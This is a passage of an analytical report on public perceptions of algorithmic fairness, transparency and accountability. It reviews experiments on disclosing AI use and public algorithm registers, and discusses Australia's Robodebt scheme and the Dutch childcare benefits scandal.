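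This is good evidence that people's own results affect their judgement of fairness, but weaker evidence that they judge by little else. The result, the bias and the workers' expectations together explained only 18 percent of the variation in ratings. Workers with a postgraduate degree gave nearly the same ratings whether or not they passed.

A bad result can also give someone a reason to think an algorithm is unfair. Before learning their result, 426 of the 579 workers expected to pass. A competent worker who fails a test of competence has reason to doubt the test, and here she would be right, because the results were random. Two of the six questions were really about accuracy, such as whether the process would "make mistakes". But self-interest, or something like it, probably also played a part, because even workers who had expected to fail thought the algorithm was less fair when they failed.

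The experiment was also a weak test of procedure. Workers read only a few sentences about how other people had designed the process, and they had no say in it, whereas the fictitious mining company promised a residents' committee. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions may have been too weak, and that workers disagreed about whether human involvement would remove bias or add it.

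### Human and machine decision-makers

A stronger test of procedure is to have people judge the same decision made by a human and by an algorithm. Fourteen of the studies that Starke and colleagues reviewed did this, with conflicting results. In one survey, 54 percent of respondents thought AI would make fairer decisions and 33 percent thought a human would. Participants in a study of university admissions also favoured the algorithm. In studies of criminal justice, hiring and the division of shared tasks, participants mostly favoured human decision-makers because they believed that algorithms ignore context.

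The kind of task explains some of the conflict. In one experiment, people thought humans and algorithms equally fair at mechanical work, such as scheduling, but humans fairer at work that needs judgement. Another study found that algorithms seemed fairer for simple decisions and humans for complex ones. In an experiment in Germany and the United States, algorithms scored higher for consistency and humans for personal treatment, so which seems fairer depends on whether a decision seems to need consistency or personal treatment.

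Perceived fairness also depends on which humans would otherwise decide. In an American experiment on policing, Black respondents rated automated decisions as fairer than human ones, but only when they felt their group was poorly represented among the human decision-makers. These respondents had reason to distrust the human procedure, and the algorithm offered a way to avoid it.

*Fairness perceptions of algorithmic decision-making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the review, covers 58 studies, still almost all from Western democracies. Later work has added few experiments. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) collected 251 publications on attitudes to AI, more than half of them from 2023 and 2024. Nearly 60 percent relied on surveys and only 12 percent on survey experiments. It reports that earlier literature suggests people tend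 to support AI that adds to human ability and to be more sceptical of AI that seems to replace human judgement.

Many of the experiments on human and machine decisions date from before 2021, when participants could reasonably assume that an algorithm would score a few fixed items and miss everything else. A language model can now read an applicant's whole letter and ask about a gap in her career. This may weaken the complaint that algorithms ignore context, but it does not satisfy people who want a person to decide.

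People also have firm views about what a decision should take into account. *AI Governance* (2022) describes focus groups in which the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government body, consulted 41 people. One case was a supermarket that used AI to score job applicants' video answers. Of the participants, 38 thought it fair to consider skills and experience, 26 tone of voice and mannerisms, and only 8 ethnicity or accent. A designer would find it hard to meet these expectations, because a system that scores tone of voice may well pick up accent too.

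These views can change when people learn what the information is for. In a study of software that advises on whether to release defendants before trial, respondents generally disliked the use of race and gender. Many more supported using them after learning that this could lead to better results for minority groups. So people object to a procedure partly because of the outcomes they expect from it.

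### Do procedures matter to people who lose?

The procedure seems to affect how fair people think a decision is even when they know their own result, which suggests that perceived fairness is not mostly self-interest. *Applicants' Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-Driven Hiring Procedures* reports four studies in which Mechanical Turk participants took the role of job applicants. They thought recruitment by algorithm less fair than recruitment by a person, with or without an algorithm's help. This difference persisted regardless of the outcome, though the outcome may still have affected their judgements. The jobs were imaginary, so participants lost nothing when they failed.

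People with no personal stake also object to procedures. *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus* analysed 3,697 written explanations of why a described use of automated decisions seemed fair or unfair. Respondents were judging short descriptions, not decisions about themselves, and they wrote about flawed data, effects on society and the role of humans in the decisions.

Evidence from people with more control over the result is harder to interpret. In one study that Starke and colleagues describe, people thought an algorithm's division of resources was fairer when they could adjust it. They may have valued having a say, or they may have used the adjustments to get a better share. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to let people give their views without changing the result.

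Perceived fairness seems to affect what people do as well as what they think. In a survey about algorithms in university admissions, students who thought the process and the results were fair were less inclined to protest. Whether they would leave the university was linked only to the perceived fairness of the process, while the university's reputation was linked only to that of the results. These are correlations within one questionnaire, with the weaknesses already described. The link between perceived fairness and trust is less certain. Shin's studies found that perceived fairness raised trust in an algorithm's recommendations, but another study in the review found no correlation.

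Self-interest has a large effect on perceived fairness, and in the one experiment that compared the two directly, its effect was larger than that of bias against groups. But the evidence does not show that perceived fairness is mostly self-interest, because people also distinguish between procedures when their own result is the same.

Self-interest still affects ratings enough to mislead a deployer that measures fairness by asking everyone it has judged. Suppose one algorithm has equal error rates and passes 20 percent of applicants, while another is biased and passes 80 percent. On Wang and colleagues' estimates, rejections would lower the first algorithm's average rating by 0.8 × 1.03 = 0.82 points. Bias and rejections together would lower the second's by only 0.40 + 0.2 × 1.03 = 0.61 points, so the biased algorithm would look fairer. A deployer would learn more by comparing the ratings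 of people each system rejected.

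## Transparency: when openness raises trust and when it lowers it

A rejected applicant can judge whether a procedure was fair only if she knows something about it. Openness should therefore help people to trust an algorithm, or to distrust it for good reasons. But deployers can be open in several ways. They can disclose that they use AI, explain a particular decision, publish a system's data and code, or admit what has gone wrong. How useful this is depends on who receives the information:

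| | Affected person | Journalist | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that AI is in use | Can ask for a human decision or go elsewhere | Can ask why the deployer chose AI | Knows which systems to examine |
| Explanation of one decision | Can correct a wrong entry or appeal | Can compare the explanations that several people got | Can check whether the stated reasons were the real ones |
| Data and code | Can do little without expert help | Can ask an expert to test the system | Can run the system and measure its errors |
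| Record of failures | Can find out whether a fault affected her | Can report the fault and ask who answers for it | Can check whether the deployer has fixed it |

Organisations often cannot share the data with anyone but an auditor, because the data are people's records. Even full publication may do little for the people a system judges. Ofqual described its A-level algorithm in enough detail for an outsider to work through it, but this did not help pupils who had lost university places.

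Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that most people are subject to AI they did not choose to use, often without knowing it, and that nobody has time to assess every system they encounter. They conclude that documentation matters mainly because outside auditors can check it, and that the public will trust AI when people can see somebody enforcing the rules. On this view, admitting a failure could raise trust if people also saw a penalty or a remedy. The model is theoretical, and most experiments on transparency test disclosure or explanation, so there is little direct evidence on whether admitting failures helps.

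### Explaining a decision

A university class prompted the best-known early experiment. Some students noticed that their teaching assistant marked more harshly than the other assistants did. The instructor's promise to correct the grades statistically calmed them, but they became upset again when they saw the original and corrected grades side by side.

Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, tested three levels of transparency in an online course where learners marked each other's essays. All 103 learners saw their final grade. A random 39 saw nothing else, 34 also read that a statistical procedure had adjusted the grade for their markers' bias and accuracy, and 30 read this explanation and saw the individual marks and the adjustments. Kizilcec then averaged each learner's answers to four questions into a trust score from 0 to 6. Learners had also marked their own essays, so Kizilcec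 could tell whose grade was lower than they expected.

| What learners saw | Trust if the grade was lower than expected | Trust if the grade was about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, explanation and individual marks | 2.77 | 3.89 |

The explanation raised trust among disappointed learners, but adding the individual marks removed that gain. Kizilcec suggests that the marks confused people or turned their attention back to the bad result. Across all learners, the amount of information made no significant difference in trust.

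The result is suggestive at most, because each cell of the table has about 17 people. One of the four questions asked how well learners understood the grading, so an explanation could raise the trust score without making anyone more willing to rely on the system. The explanation also mentioned an "expectation maximization algorithm", which few learners could have checked. They were probably reassured instead by the statement that somebody had allowed for harsh markers, though they had no way to tell whether this was true.

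Public agencies also face a choice between giving access to an algorithm for inspection and explaining what it did. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested access and explanation separately in two imaginary cases, a refused visa and suspected welfare fraud. Explaining the decision made it seem more trustworthy. Fang and colleagues repeated the study in 2025 and confirmed this, according to FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in an online record of replications. Unlike the original study, theirs also found that access mattered. People may value access they would never use themselves because it lets someone else check the algorithm.

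Whether people get an explanation seems to matter more for trust than what the explanation contains. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024) reports two experiments in which explanations raised trust regardless of their type. The researchers suggest that people may be responding to the government's effort. By contrast, in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, an experiment on university admissions with 199 participants, better explanations improved people's understanding of the algorithm but did not change their trust in its decisions.

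A deployer could therefore gain trust without good conduct, by giving an explanation that tells people almost nothing. Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know what would change it. The second police experiment, with 1,005 participants, tested something similar by adding advice on what else a person could do. *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), an earlier summary of the research, reports that this had a "limited but real" effect on trust. So the addition most useful to the citizen earned the police only a little more trust than a plain explanation did.

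### Admitting to the use of AI

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and in each one people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that students' trust in a professor fell by 16 percent when they learned that AI had helped with grading. Investors trusted a firm 18 percent less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20 percent less.

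Trust still fell when people softened the disclosure, for example by saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had checked it. In their article *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann add that a positive view of technology reduced the effect slightly. They also found that trust fell furthest when somebody else revealed the use of AI.

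To find out why disclosing AI use can lower trust, Schilke and Reimann (2026), in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, asked 130 Americans to imagine that an acquaintance in human resources had told them she was using ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Seventy-six questioned whether this was appropriate. They wrote that it was not common practice, that she was taking the easy route and that it seemed insincere. A further experiment supported a sequence in which people see someone's use of AI as unusual, then doubt that person's commitment and authenticity, and then trust them less. A replication gave the same pattern.

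Schilke and Reimann asked whether the acquaintance's *disclosure* was appropriate, but the answers they quote are mostly complaints about her use of ChatGPT. People seem to mind the use, and the disclosure is how they find out. Someone who says nothing benefits because people assume she did the work herself. The experiments therefore show that people lose trust in someone when they learn she used AI, not that they dislike honesty.

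The penalty also seems to affect the writer more than the work. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people trusted the quality of a text equally whether or not its writer had used AI, but saw writers who had used it as less qualified and less hard-working.

Research from 2026 shows that how much disclosure lowers trust depends on the circumstances. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) gave 40 readers news articles with different amounts of information about AI's role. Trust fell only when the disclosure was detailed, though even a one-line note made readers check sources more. Yet focus group participants want more than a bare label, according to *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?*, a review of the evidence by Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen (2026). People may sincerely want details that make them more wary.

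The effect of disclosing AI use also depends on the reason for using it and on the product. In an experiment with 1,171 people, *Perceived Legitimacy Matters* (Li and Lu, 2026) found that AI-generated news images lowered trust in a news organisation compared with real photographs, however the organisation disclosed them. But people reacted better when it said the reason was to protect victims' privacy than when it said the reason was to save money. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* reports that labelling advertisements as AI-made cut the share of people who clicked on them by 2.23 percentage points. The drop was larger for handmade goods and smaller when the advertisement stressed machine efficiency.

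It is less clear how widely the findings apply. Lucau and colleagues point out that the experiments they reviewed all used American, Dutch or British participants. *See, trust, and interact* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a small field experiment at a Chinese high school, found that the effects of disclosure depended on the context. Most of this research also concerns work that people expect a person to do, such as teaching, design or journalism. They may not expect a person to score tax returns for signs of fraud, so a tax office that discloses its use of an algorithm could lose less trust.

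### A Swiss experiment on donating data

Unlike these disclosure experiments, Wildemann and Ambach (2026), in *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, asked people to hand over something of their own. They built a chatbot that answered questions about upcoming votes in Switzerland, where people vote on ballot initiatives several times a year. It used Apertus, an open-source language model developed by two Swiss universities, and ran on Swiss servers.

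In January and early February 2026, the researchers recruited about half their participants through LinkedIn, universities and personal contacts, and the rest through a commercial panel. Of the 291 people who started, 205 finished and passed an attention check. Each participant asked the chatbot at least two questions. The researchers then asked them to donate the anonymised conversation to train the open-source model. The request was sensitive because questions about a vote can reveal political views.

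Wildemann and Ambach randomly varied how they made the request. Some participants saw a label, based on food nutrition labels, with facts about who had made the model, its data sources, its privacy protection and how it produced answers. Some got a dashboard for setting how much data to share, for what purposes, where to store it and for how long. Everyone else had only a short text and a yes-or-no choice.

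| Version of the request | Participants | Share who agreed to donate |
|---|---|---|
| Short text only | 50 | 90.0% |
| Label | 53 | 90.6% |
| Dashboard | 45 | 93.3% |
| Label and dashboard | 57 | 93.0% |

Overall, 91.7 percent agreed. The label made a difference of 0.2 percentage points and the dashboard 2.8, and neither was statistically significant.

This is a poor test of transparency. People who saw the label felt no better informed than those who did not, and 90 percent agreed to the plain request, which left little room for improvement. Wildemann and Ambach acknowledge both problems, but they also calculate that the data favour a true absence of effects. That claim is too strong, because with 110 people who saw the label and 95 who did not, the margin of error on the difference is between 7 and 8 points either way. The experiment could easily have missed a gain of 5 points.

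The dashboard made people feel more in control, and they used it. About 74 percent were willing to share whole conversations, but 68 percent allowed academic research only, 69 percent wanted storage in Switzerland or the European Union, and 60 percent wanted the data deleted once they had served their purpose. A yes-or-no question would have counted every donor simply as willing, so organisations that rely on a single consent rate as evidence of a social licence may be overlooking conditions like these.

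Wildemann and Ambach think the project's academic, civic and non-commercial character explains the high rate, and their paper's title also suggests that context influenced people. The 120 participants who wrote about their reasons most often mentioned improving AI (22 percent), supporting democracy (18 percent) and helping research (17 percent), and 17 percent did not consider the data personal. But every participant had the same context. To find out whether it mattered, the researchers would have had to make the same request to some people on behalf of, say, a foreign advertising company.

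Participants may also have found it embarrassing to refuse a project that supports Swiss democracy. The researchers never stored the conversations, so the donation was not real, but participants learned this only at the end. Agreement was far lower in the Australian survey about sharing GP records for research. This may be because the Swiss project had a civic setting, or because two questions about a referendum reveal much less than a medical history.

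General trust in the country's institutions is not an obvious explanation either. Lucau and colleagues compared Denmark with Romania, using figures from several surveys. In spring 2026, 67 percent of Danes and 25 percent of Romanians tended to trust their parliament. Yet trust in AI averaged 4.1 on a seven-point scale in Romania and 3.8 in Denmark. Two countries are too few to settle the question, and trusting AI is different from donating data to it. Still, the comparison is a reason to consider a project's purpose and who runs it before crediting the country's general level of trust.

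### Public registers of algorithms

Public agencies use many algorithms on people who will never see a consent form or an explanation, so some governments publish registers of these algorithms. Amsterdam and Helsinki were the first cities to do so. According to The Next Web's *Amsterdam and Helsinki become first cities to launch AI registers*, Helsinki began with four chatbots and a system for managing the library's collection. Amsterdam's first entries included automated parking control and an algorithm that estimated whether a holiday let was illegal. Each entry described the data, the system's logic and who governed it. Cision's *Helsinki and Amsterdam first cities in the world to launch open AI register*, the launch announcement, invited residents to send feedback and presented openness as a way to strengthen trust in the city.

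According to NL Digital Government, a Dutch government website, Amsterdam's example helped to inspire a national register. By May 2026 the national Algorithm Register had 1,432 entries. Entries give an algorithm's purpose, its category, any impact assessment and whether it is still in use. Their quality varies. Amsterdam's entry for the holiday-let algorithm, for example, marks it as out of use and leaves the impact assessment blank. Foreign readers face another obstacle because the English version calls applications for welfare benefits "life support" applications.

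The United Kingdom began more slowly. It published the first version of its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021, and early pilots with government departments, police forces and regulators produced six reports, according to OECD OPSI, an international observatory of public-sector innovation. In February 2024 the government announced that the standard would become compulsory for central departments. Other public bodies need only consider it. *UK algorithmic transparency recording standard* reports that there were 125 records by spring 2026. These included every tool that departments had identified as covered by the standard by March 2025, but the identification exercise left out the public bodies attached to those departments.

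A British algorithmic transparency record has a plain-language summary for the public and a detailed account for experts, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. The records cover the training data, the technology, how risks are managed and the part that trained staff play in decisions, according to Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published*. Under the UK government's *Algorithmic transparency recording standard guidance for public sector bodies*, departments may withhold information that could endanger safety, prejudice law enforcement or a company's commercial interests, or help people to game a process.

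It is unclear how many members of the public read algorithm registers, and few people are likely to look up an algorithm they have not heard of. The template page of the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2021) lists journalists, academic researchers, campaigners and other public bodies among the intended readers. A register can be useful even if only these people consult it. For example, a journalist can ask why an impact assessment is blank or find out that an algorithm is missing.

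There is no good evidence yet that registers have changed public trust. The experiments on access suggest they might, since Fang's replication found an effect, but those participants had been told about the access. A register that people have never heard of cannot reassure them directly. Requiring publication does not guarantee a useful document either. Australian government bodies have had to publish statements on their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many were hard to find or contained little information.

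### If hiding pays

If disclosing the use of AI lowers trust, a deployer that cares only about trust has a reason to keep quiet. The usual reply is that being found out lowers trust more. Schilke and Reimann's results support this, as does *How the Source of AI Disclosure Shapes Psychological Mechanisms and User Responses* (Choi and Zo, 2026), a preliminary study of 60 people. Its participants lost more trust and felt more betrayed when other people revealed the use of AI than when the system disclosed it.

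But this gives a deployer a reason to be open only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose that disclosure would lower investors' trust in a firm by 18 percent, as in the experiment, and that exposure would lower it by 30 percent, an invented figure. On average, the firm would lose less trust by hiding its use of AI whenever the chance of exposure is below 18 ÷ 30, or 60 percent. A lecturer whose students can recognise a chatbot's style may well face a chance higher than that, but a lender whose applicants never see the software probably does not. Journalists did expose Ascension's data-sharing with Google, but nobody can count the projects that have stayed secret. Laws that require disclosure, and inspectors who look for breaches, make exposure more likely and add a penalty.

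A legal requirement also stops concealment from becoming a competitive advantage. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), voluntary disclosure does not become a workable standard, because honest researchers would be penalised while others kept quiet, giving them a reason to stop disclosing. It proposes a remedy based on pre-registration, in which scientists publish their plans before an experiment. Many researchers at first resented pre-registration as an admission that they were untrustworthy, but over about a decade it became a mark of quality, largely because leading journals required it.

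*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) gives a reason to think the same could happen with AI. It cites research in which readers trusted AI-written material less when they believed it was mixed with material that did not come from AI. With reliable labels on everything, readers would at least not have to guess. Schilke and Reimann think the penalty may fade as AI becomes more common, but say this is not yet known.

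Another reply is that the lost trust may not have been worth keeping. Clients who trust a designer because they wrongly believe she drew everything by hand have misplaced some of their trust, and telling them would serve O'Neill's aim of trusting the trustworthy. But a label does not always improve people's judgement. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* describes an experiment by Teng Lin, a doctoral student in China, in which AI labels lowered trust in true posts about science and raised it in false ones. A label showing only that AI wrote a post does not show whether the post is accurate.

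The best reason to disclose an AI system, whether or not disclosure raises trust, is that people cannot give or refuse permission for something they do not know about. A deployer that hides its system therefore has no social licence for it, even if the public is calm. A hospital might object that its software finds more cancers than its doctors do, and that announcing it would frighten some patients away. That is a real harm, which the hospital can try to reduce by explaining what the software is for and what doctors still do. But if it kept quiet, it would be deciding for the patients that their objections do not count, and it would risk losing the confidence of all of them if the secret came out.

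This duty has limits. A benefits office that published the exact rules of its fraud software would help fraudsters avoid it, and Britain's exemptions take account of this risk. Telling claimants that the software exists, and that they can challenge a decision based on it, helps fraudsters much less.

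## Accountability: who answers when a system does harm

The right to challenge a decision is of little use unless somebody has to answer the challenge. Accountability means that a named party must answer for a system, and that others can make that party correct mistakes, compensate people or stop. The Dutch political scientist Mark Bovens proposed a definition that many researchers use. The responsible party must have a duty to explain what it did. A forum, such as a court, an ombudsman or a parliament, must be able to question and judge the explanation. The party must also be able to face consequences if the forum judges against it.

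Each of these parts can be missing when a system is automated. Suppose a council buys software that selects benefit claims for fraud checks, and it wrongly flags hundreds of honest claimants. The council may blame the supplier, and the supplier may reply that the council chose the settings. The caseworker who has to explain a check sees only a score. A tribunal can clear one claimant but never hears from the others, most of whom do not know that software selected them. If a judge fines the council, the money comes from local taxpayers, including the claimants.

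Paper bureaucracies can fail in the same ways. Automation lets a mistake reach far more people before anyone has to answer for it.

### Robodebt

Australians on unemployment, student and parenting payments report their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the government's welfare agency, and each payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office has their earnings for the whole year. In 2015 the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, began comparing the two sets of figures automatically to find people it had overpaid. Australians called the scheme Robodebt.

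The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method. Suppose, with simplified benefit rules, that Mia earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July, the start of the Australian tax year, until December. She then stops work to study, claims a student payment and truthfully reports no earnings. The rules let her earn A$400 a fortnight before her payment falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar.

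1. The tax office's records show that Mia earned 13 × 2,000 = A$26,000 in the year.
2. The program divides this by the year's 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 for each.
3. Mia reported nothing in the 13 fortnights when she was on the student payment, so the program infers that she hid A$1,000 every time.
4. The department invites her to prove otherwise.
5. If she does not, it works out that each payment should have been 0.5 × (1,000 − 400) = A$300 lower, and demands 13 × 300 = A$3,900.

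Mia owes nothing. Like Mia, Deanna Amato, whose test case ended the scheme, had worked for half a year and then studied. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), Centrelink claimed that she owed A$2,754, wrote to her old address, added a penalty when she did not reply and seized her tax refund. After she went to court, Centrelink cut the debt to A$1.48, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

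The method is accurate only for people with steady earnings, and hardly anyone on these payments had steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the payment records for the official inquiry, writes on the blog Austaxpolicy that among people with earnings, fewer than 3 percent of those on youth payments and around 5 percent of those on unemployment or student payments had a stable income over the year.

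Robodebt was unlawful because the law based each payment on the recipient's income in that fortnight, and a yearly average is not evidence of fortnightly income. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court* quotes the judge's order that Centrelink "could not have been satisfied that a debt was owed" in the amount it claimed. Officials had sometimes used averages before, but often only when the recipient agreed that the figure was right. The new scheme applied them automatically whenever people did not supply better information, according to extracts from the inquiry's report on the website of the advocacy group Self-Employed Australia.

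### Why the complaints failed

Australia had plenty of forums that could have stopped Robodebt. Critics were publicly questioning its accuracy and legality by the end of 2016, but the government did not abandon it until November 2019.

*Beyond the bubble that is Robodebt* (Braithwaite, 2020) describes what happened to people who complained. Staff no longer checked discrepancies with employers, and the notices did not explain how Centrelink had calculated the debt. People had to find payslips up to seven years old, sometimes from businesses that had closed, and many paid because it was easier. Those who went to a tribunal routinely had their debts reduced or cancelled. One tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled against the government in 2017, but the tribunal did not publish such rulings. The government could have appealed, which would have led to an open hearing, but it chose not to.

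Officials also misled the people who were supposed to check them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in another department in 2015, while they were preparing the proposal for a cabinet committee. The committee approved a version that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal advice against it. Centrelink paused the scheme in January 2017, but resumed it after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded that year that it complied with the law. The commission found that another official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

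Braithwaite cites several scholars who thought public anger about welfare fraud had allowed the government to claim a social licence for Robodebt. But a social licence has to come from the people an activity affects, and most people angry about fraud would never receive a debt notice. By 2019, most Australians who had heard of the scheme wanted to end it.

The government conceded Amato's case a week before the hearing. In 2022 a newly elected government set up a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry. Prime Minister Albanese's statement in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes its verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which would restore a missing part of accountability. It recommended that the government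 tell people in plain language when it automates decisions, give them a clear way to seek a review, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. It also recommended giving a public body the power to audit such systems, placing a legal duty on department heads to help the Ombudsman, and allowing the government to discipline them after they have left.

The consequences came late and fell mostly on taxpayers. In June 2026 a judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, bringing the cost of the Robodebt scheme to more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). SBS also reports that some people had gone without food or died by suicide because of the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people the Royal Commission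 had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and four had not. It did not refer the two for prosecution because key admissions they had made to investigators were not admissible in a criminal trial.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The program behind Robodebt did simple arithmetic, whereas the Dutch tax administration, which also pays parents a childcare allowance, used a model that learned from past claims. From 2013 the model scored each application for the risk that it was wrong. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that an official checked the applications with the highest scores but could not see why the model had scored them highly. Not being a Dutch citizen raised an applicant's score. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality.

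Officials used the score only to decide whom to look at. The worst harm came afterwards, because the administration read the law as all or nothing. A parent who had received €10,000 could have to return all of it if she could not prove that she had paid the last €200 of her own share of the fees. Officials labelled many parents deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which barred them from ordinary repayment plans. Tens of thousands of parents were victims, and some lost their homes or jobs. It is unclear how much of the harm began with a score, because officials also investigated all the clients of certain childcare agencies together, without relying on the model.

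Parents could appeal, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading. Some parents who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. A parliamentary committee published its findings as *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, and the whole government resigned in January 2021. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax administration. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party again won the most seats in the election two months after the resignation, and he led the next government.

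Another Dutch case had gone better for the people affected. *Exploring citizens' stances on AI in public services* (Schmager, Grøder and colleagues, 2024) describes how campaigners and citizens challenged a government system that combined databases to detect welfare fraud. The courts found that it violated citizens' rights because it was not transparent and threatened their privacy. They were ruling on the system itself, whereas the judges in the childcare cases mostly saw one family's missing paperwork at a time.

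### Did the scandals reduce trust?

It seems obvious that Robodebt damaged public trust, but the national figures are not enough to establish it. In the Australian Public Service Commission's survey *Trust in Australian public services* (2023), 63 percent of Centrelink's users trusted it, compared with 79 percent for Medicare, the public health insurer. Centrelink can refuse people money they need, so it may always have been less popular. By 2025 its ratings for trust, satisfaction or both had risen by more than five points, according to the 2025 edition. Australians' trust in their political institutions reached a record low in 2019, but the decline had begun in 2007, eight years before Robodebt.

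In the Netherlands, a research group led by the sociologist Godfried Engbersen found that trust in the national government fell from nearly 70 percent in April 2020 to about 30 percent in September 2021. The government resigned during that period, but other events may also have contributed to the fall. April 2020 was the start of the pandemic, when people in many countries rallied behind their governments, and the Dutch then lived through lockdowns and months of failed coalition talks.

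National averages would also miss a severe effect on a small group. The Robodebt class action covered some 648,000 people, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, or roughly 3 percent of Australian adults. If all of them had trusted the government before and none did afterwards, national trust would have fallen by about 3 points, which a poll of 1,000 people could easily miss. Braithwaite predicted that such people would avoid the authorities and might turn to undeclared work. That is plausible, but her article does not measure it. Researchers could test it by comparing people who received false debts with similar people who did not.

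### Trusting those who enforce the rules

Ordinary people depend on forums partly because they cannot tell good systems from bad ones. Knowles and Richards explain that to trust a particular system as one trusts a colleague, a person would have to judge how competent and well run it is, decide whether to accept its risks, and then choose to use it. Most people lack the expertise for the judgement and do not know the risks. Some also have no choice, as when an algorithm checked Amato's payments without anyone asking her whether she wanted it to.

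Knowles and Richards draw on sociologists who study how people trust institutions too complex to inspect. A patient trusts her doctor without testing the doctor's knowledge because she recognises the white coat and believes that medicine has rules and that somebody punishes doctors who break them. Knowles and Richards argue that people distrust AI because it lacks such safeguards, and that most people do not need to know how it works. If so, regulators should publicise the harmful systems they shut down, to show that they enforce the rules.

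They also predict that explaining to the public how an AI system works would lower trust, because it would imply that each person has to check the system alone. The experiments on transparency do not support this, since short explanations generally raised trust or left it unchanged. But most of these explanations covered a single decision rather than how the model works.

People may also distrust the enforcers, which is a more serious difficulty. Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018. Although 82 percent thought that AI and robots needed careful management, only 26 percent had at least a fair amount of confidence in the federal government to manage AI in the public's interest. Technology companies did better, at 41 percent, but no institution reached half. More recent polls also show that Americans have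 little trust in their government to regulate AI, so a new federal inspector might reassure very few of them.

People can want rules from a government they distrust. Zhang and Dafoe cite earlier research in which people who trusted others less were more likely to support government regulation, even when they thought the government was corrupt. A later study found that people preferred regulation if they trusted the government more than big companies. But if people distrust the government, its enforcement of those rules may not produce trust.

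Knowles and Richards give a partial answer. They argue that trust is stronger when the system itself checks the people with power, so that the public doesn't have to rely on their good will or trust any single regulator. Robodebt supports this, because the Ombudsman's approval was wrong but a publicly funded legal service could still take the government to court. Anyone who trusted the Ombudsman in 2017 would have been misled, and would have had to wait until 2019 for another forum to get it right.

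### What reassures people

Schmager and colleagues interviewed 20 people in Norway in 2022, after showing them a mock-up of a welfare agency's website. The agency wanted to use their data to predict how long their sick leave would last, so that caseworkers could decide who needed a meeting. The website explained this, listed the data and made clear that a caseworker would still decide. Nineteen agreed to let the agency use the tool. About 40 percent were more comfortable with AI in public services after using the mock-up, and 20 percent were less so.

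Many participants wanted a human involved, partly so that they would have somebody to argue with. One imagined a decision made without a human and asked, "Where should I complain to?" Two others preferred no human, because they thought a caseworker might give more to applicants who beg or shout. Several struggled to understand the website's charts and legal language, and some agreed without reading everything. One said, "I don't have time to read all this, but I trust the government."

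Norwegians trust their government far more than most people do, and everyone in the study saw a version with the caseworker, so it cannot show how much difference the human made. Experiments that vary this give mixed results. Assuring people that a human remained involved helped in Aoki's study of Japanese nursing plans, but staff review made no significant difference to perceived fairness in Wang and colleagues' experiment, and a human check did not prevent the loss of trust in Schilke and Reimann's. Involving a human may therefore make AI more acceptable than AI alone, but still less acceptable than a human's own work.

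The evidence for a right to appeal comes mostly from asking people what they want. In CDEI's British focus groups, participants thought it especially important that job applicants rejected by an AI could challenge the decision, because they trusted the AI's judgement less than a person's. They thought contacting the company would be enough, without a special tribunal, provided that it replied with detailed, personal reasons.

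Support for audits and penalties is also broad but poorly tested. Most people in Gillespie and colleagues' survey wanted clear accountability and independent assurance, but they also wanted every other safeguard it listed. The best experimental evidence still comes from the Australian mining study, whose governance letter combined the residents' committee with environmental law and heavy penalties, so the penalties may explain much of the letter's effect or none of it. Researchers could test this for AI by describing the same system to everyone and varying only whether an outside auditor inspects it and whether the law can fine its owner.

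### Oversight that does little

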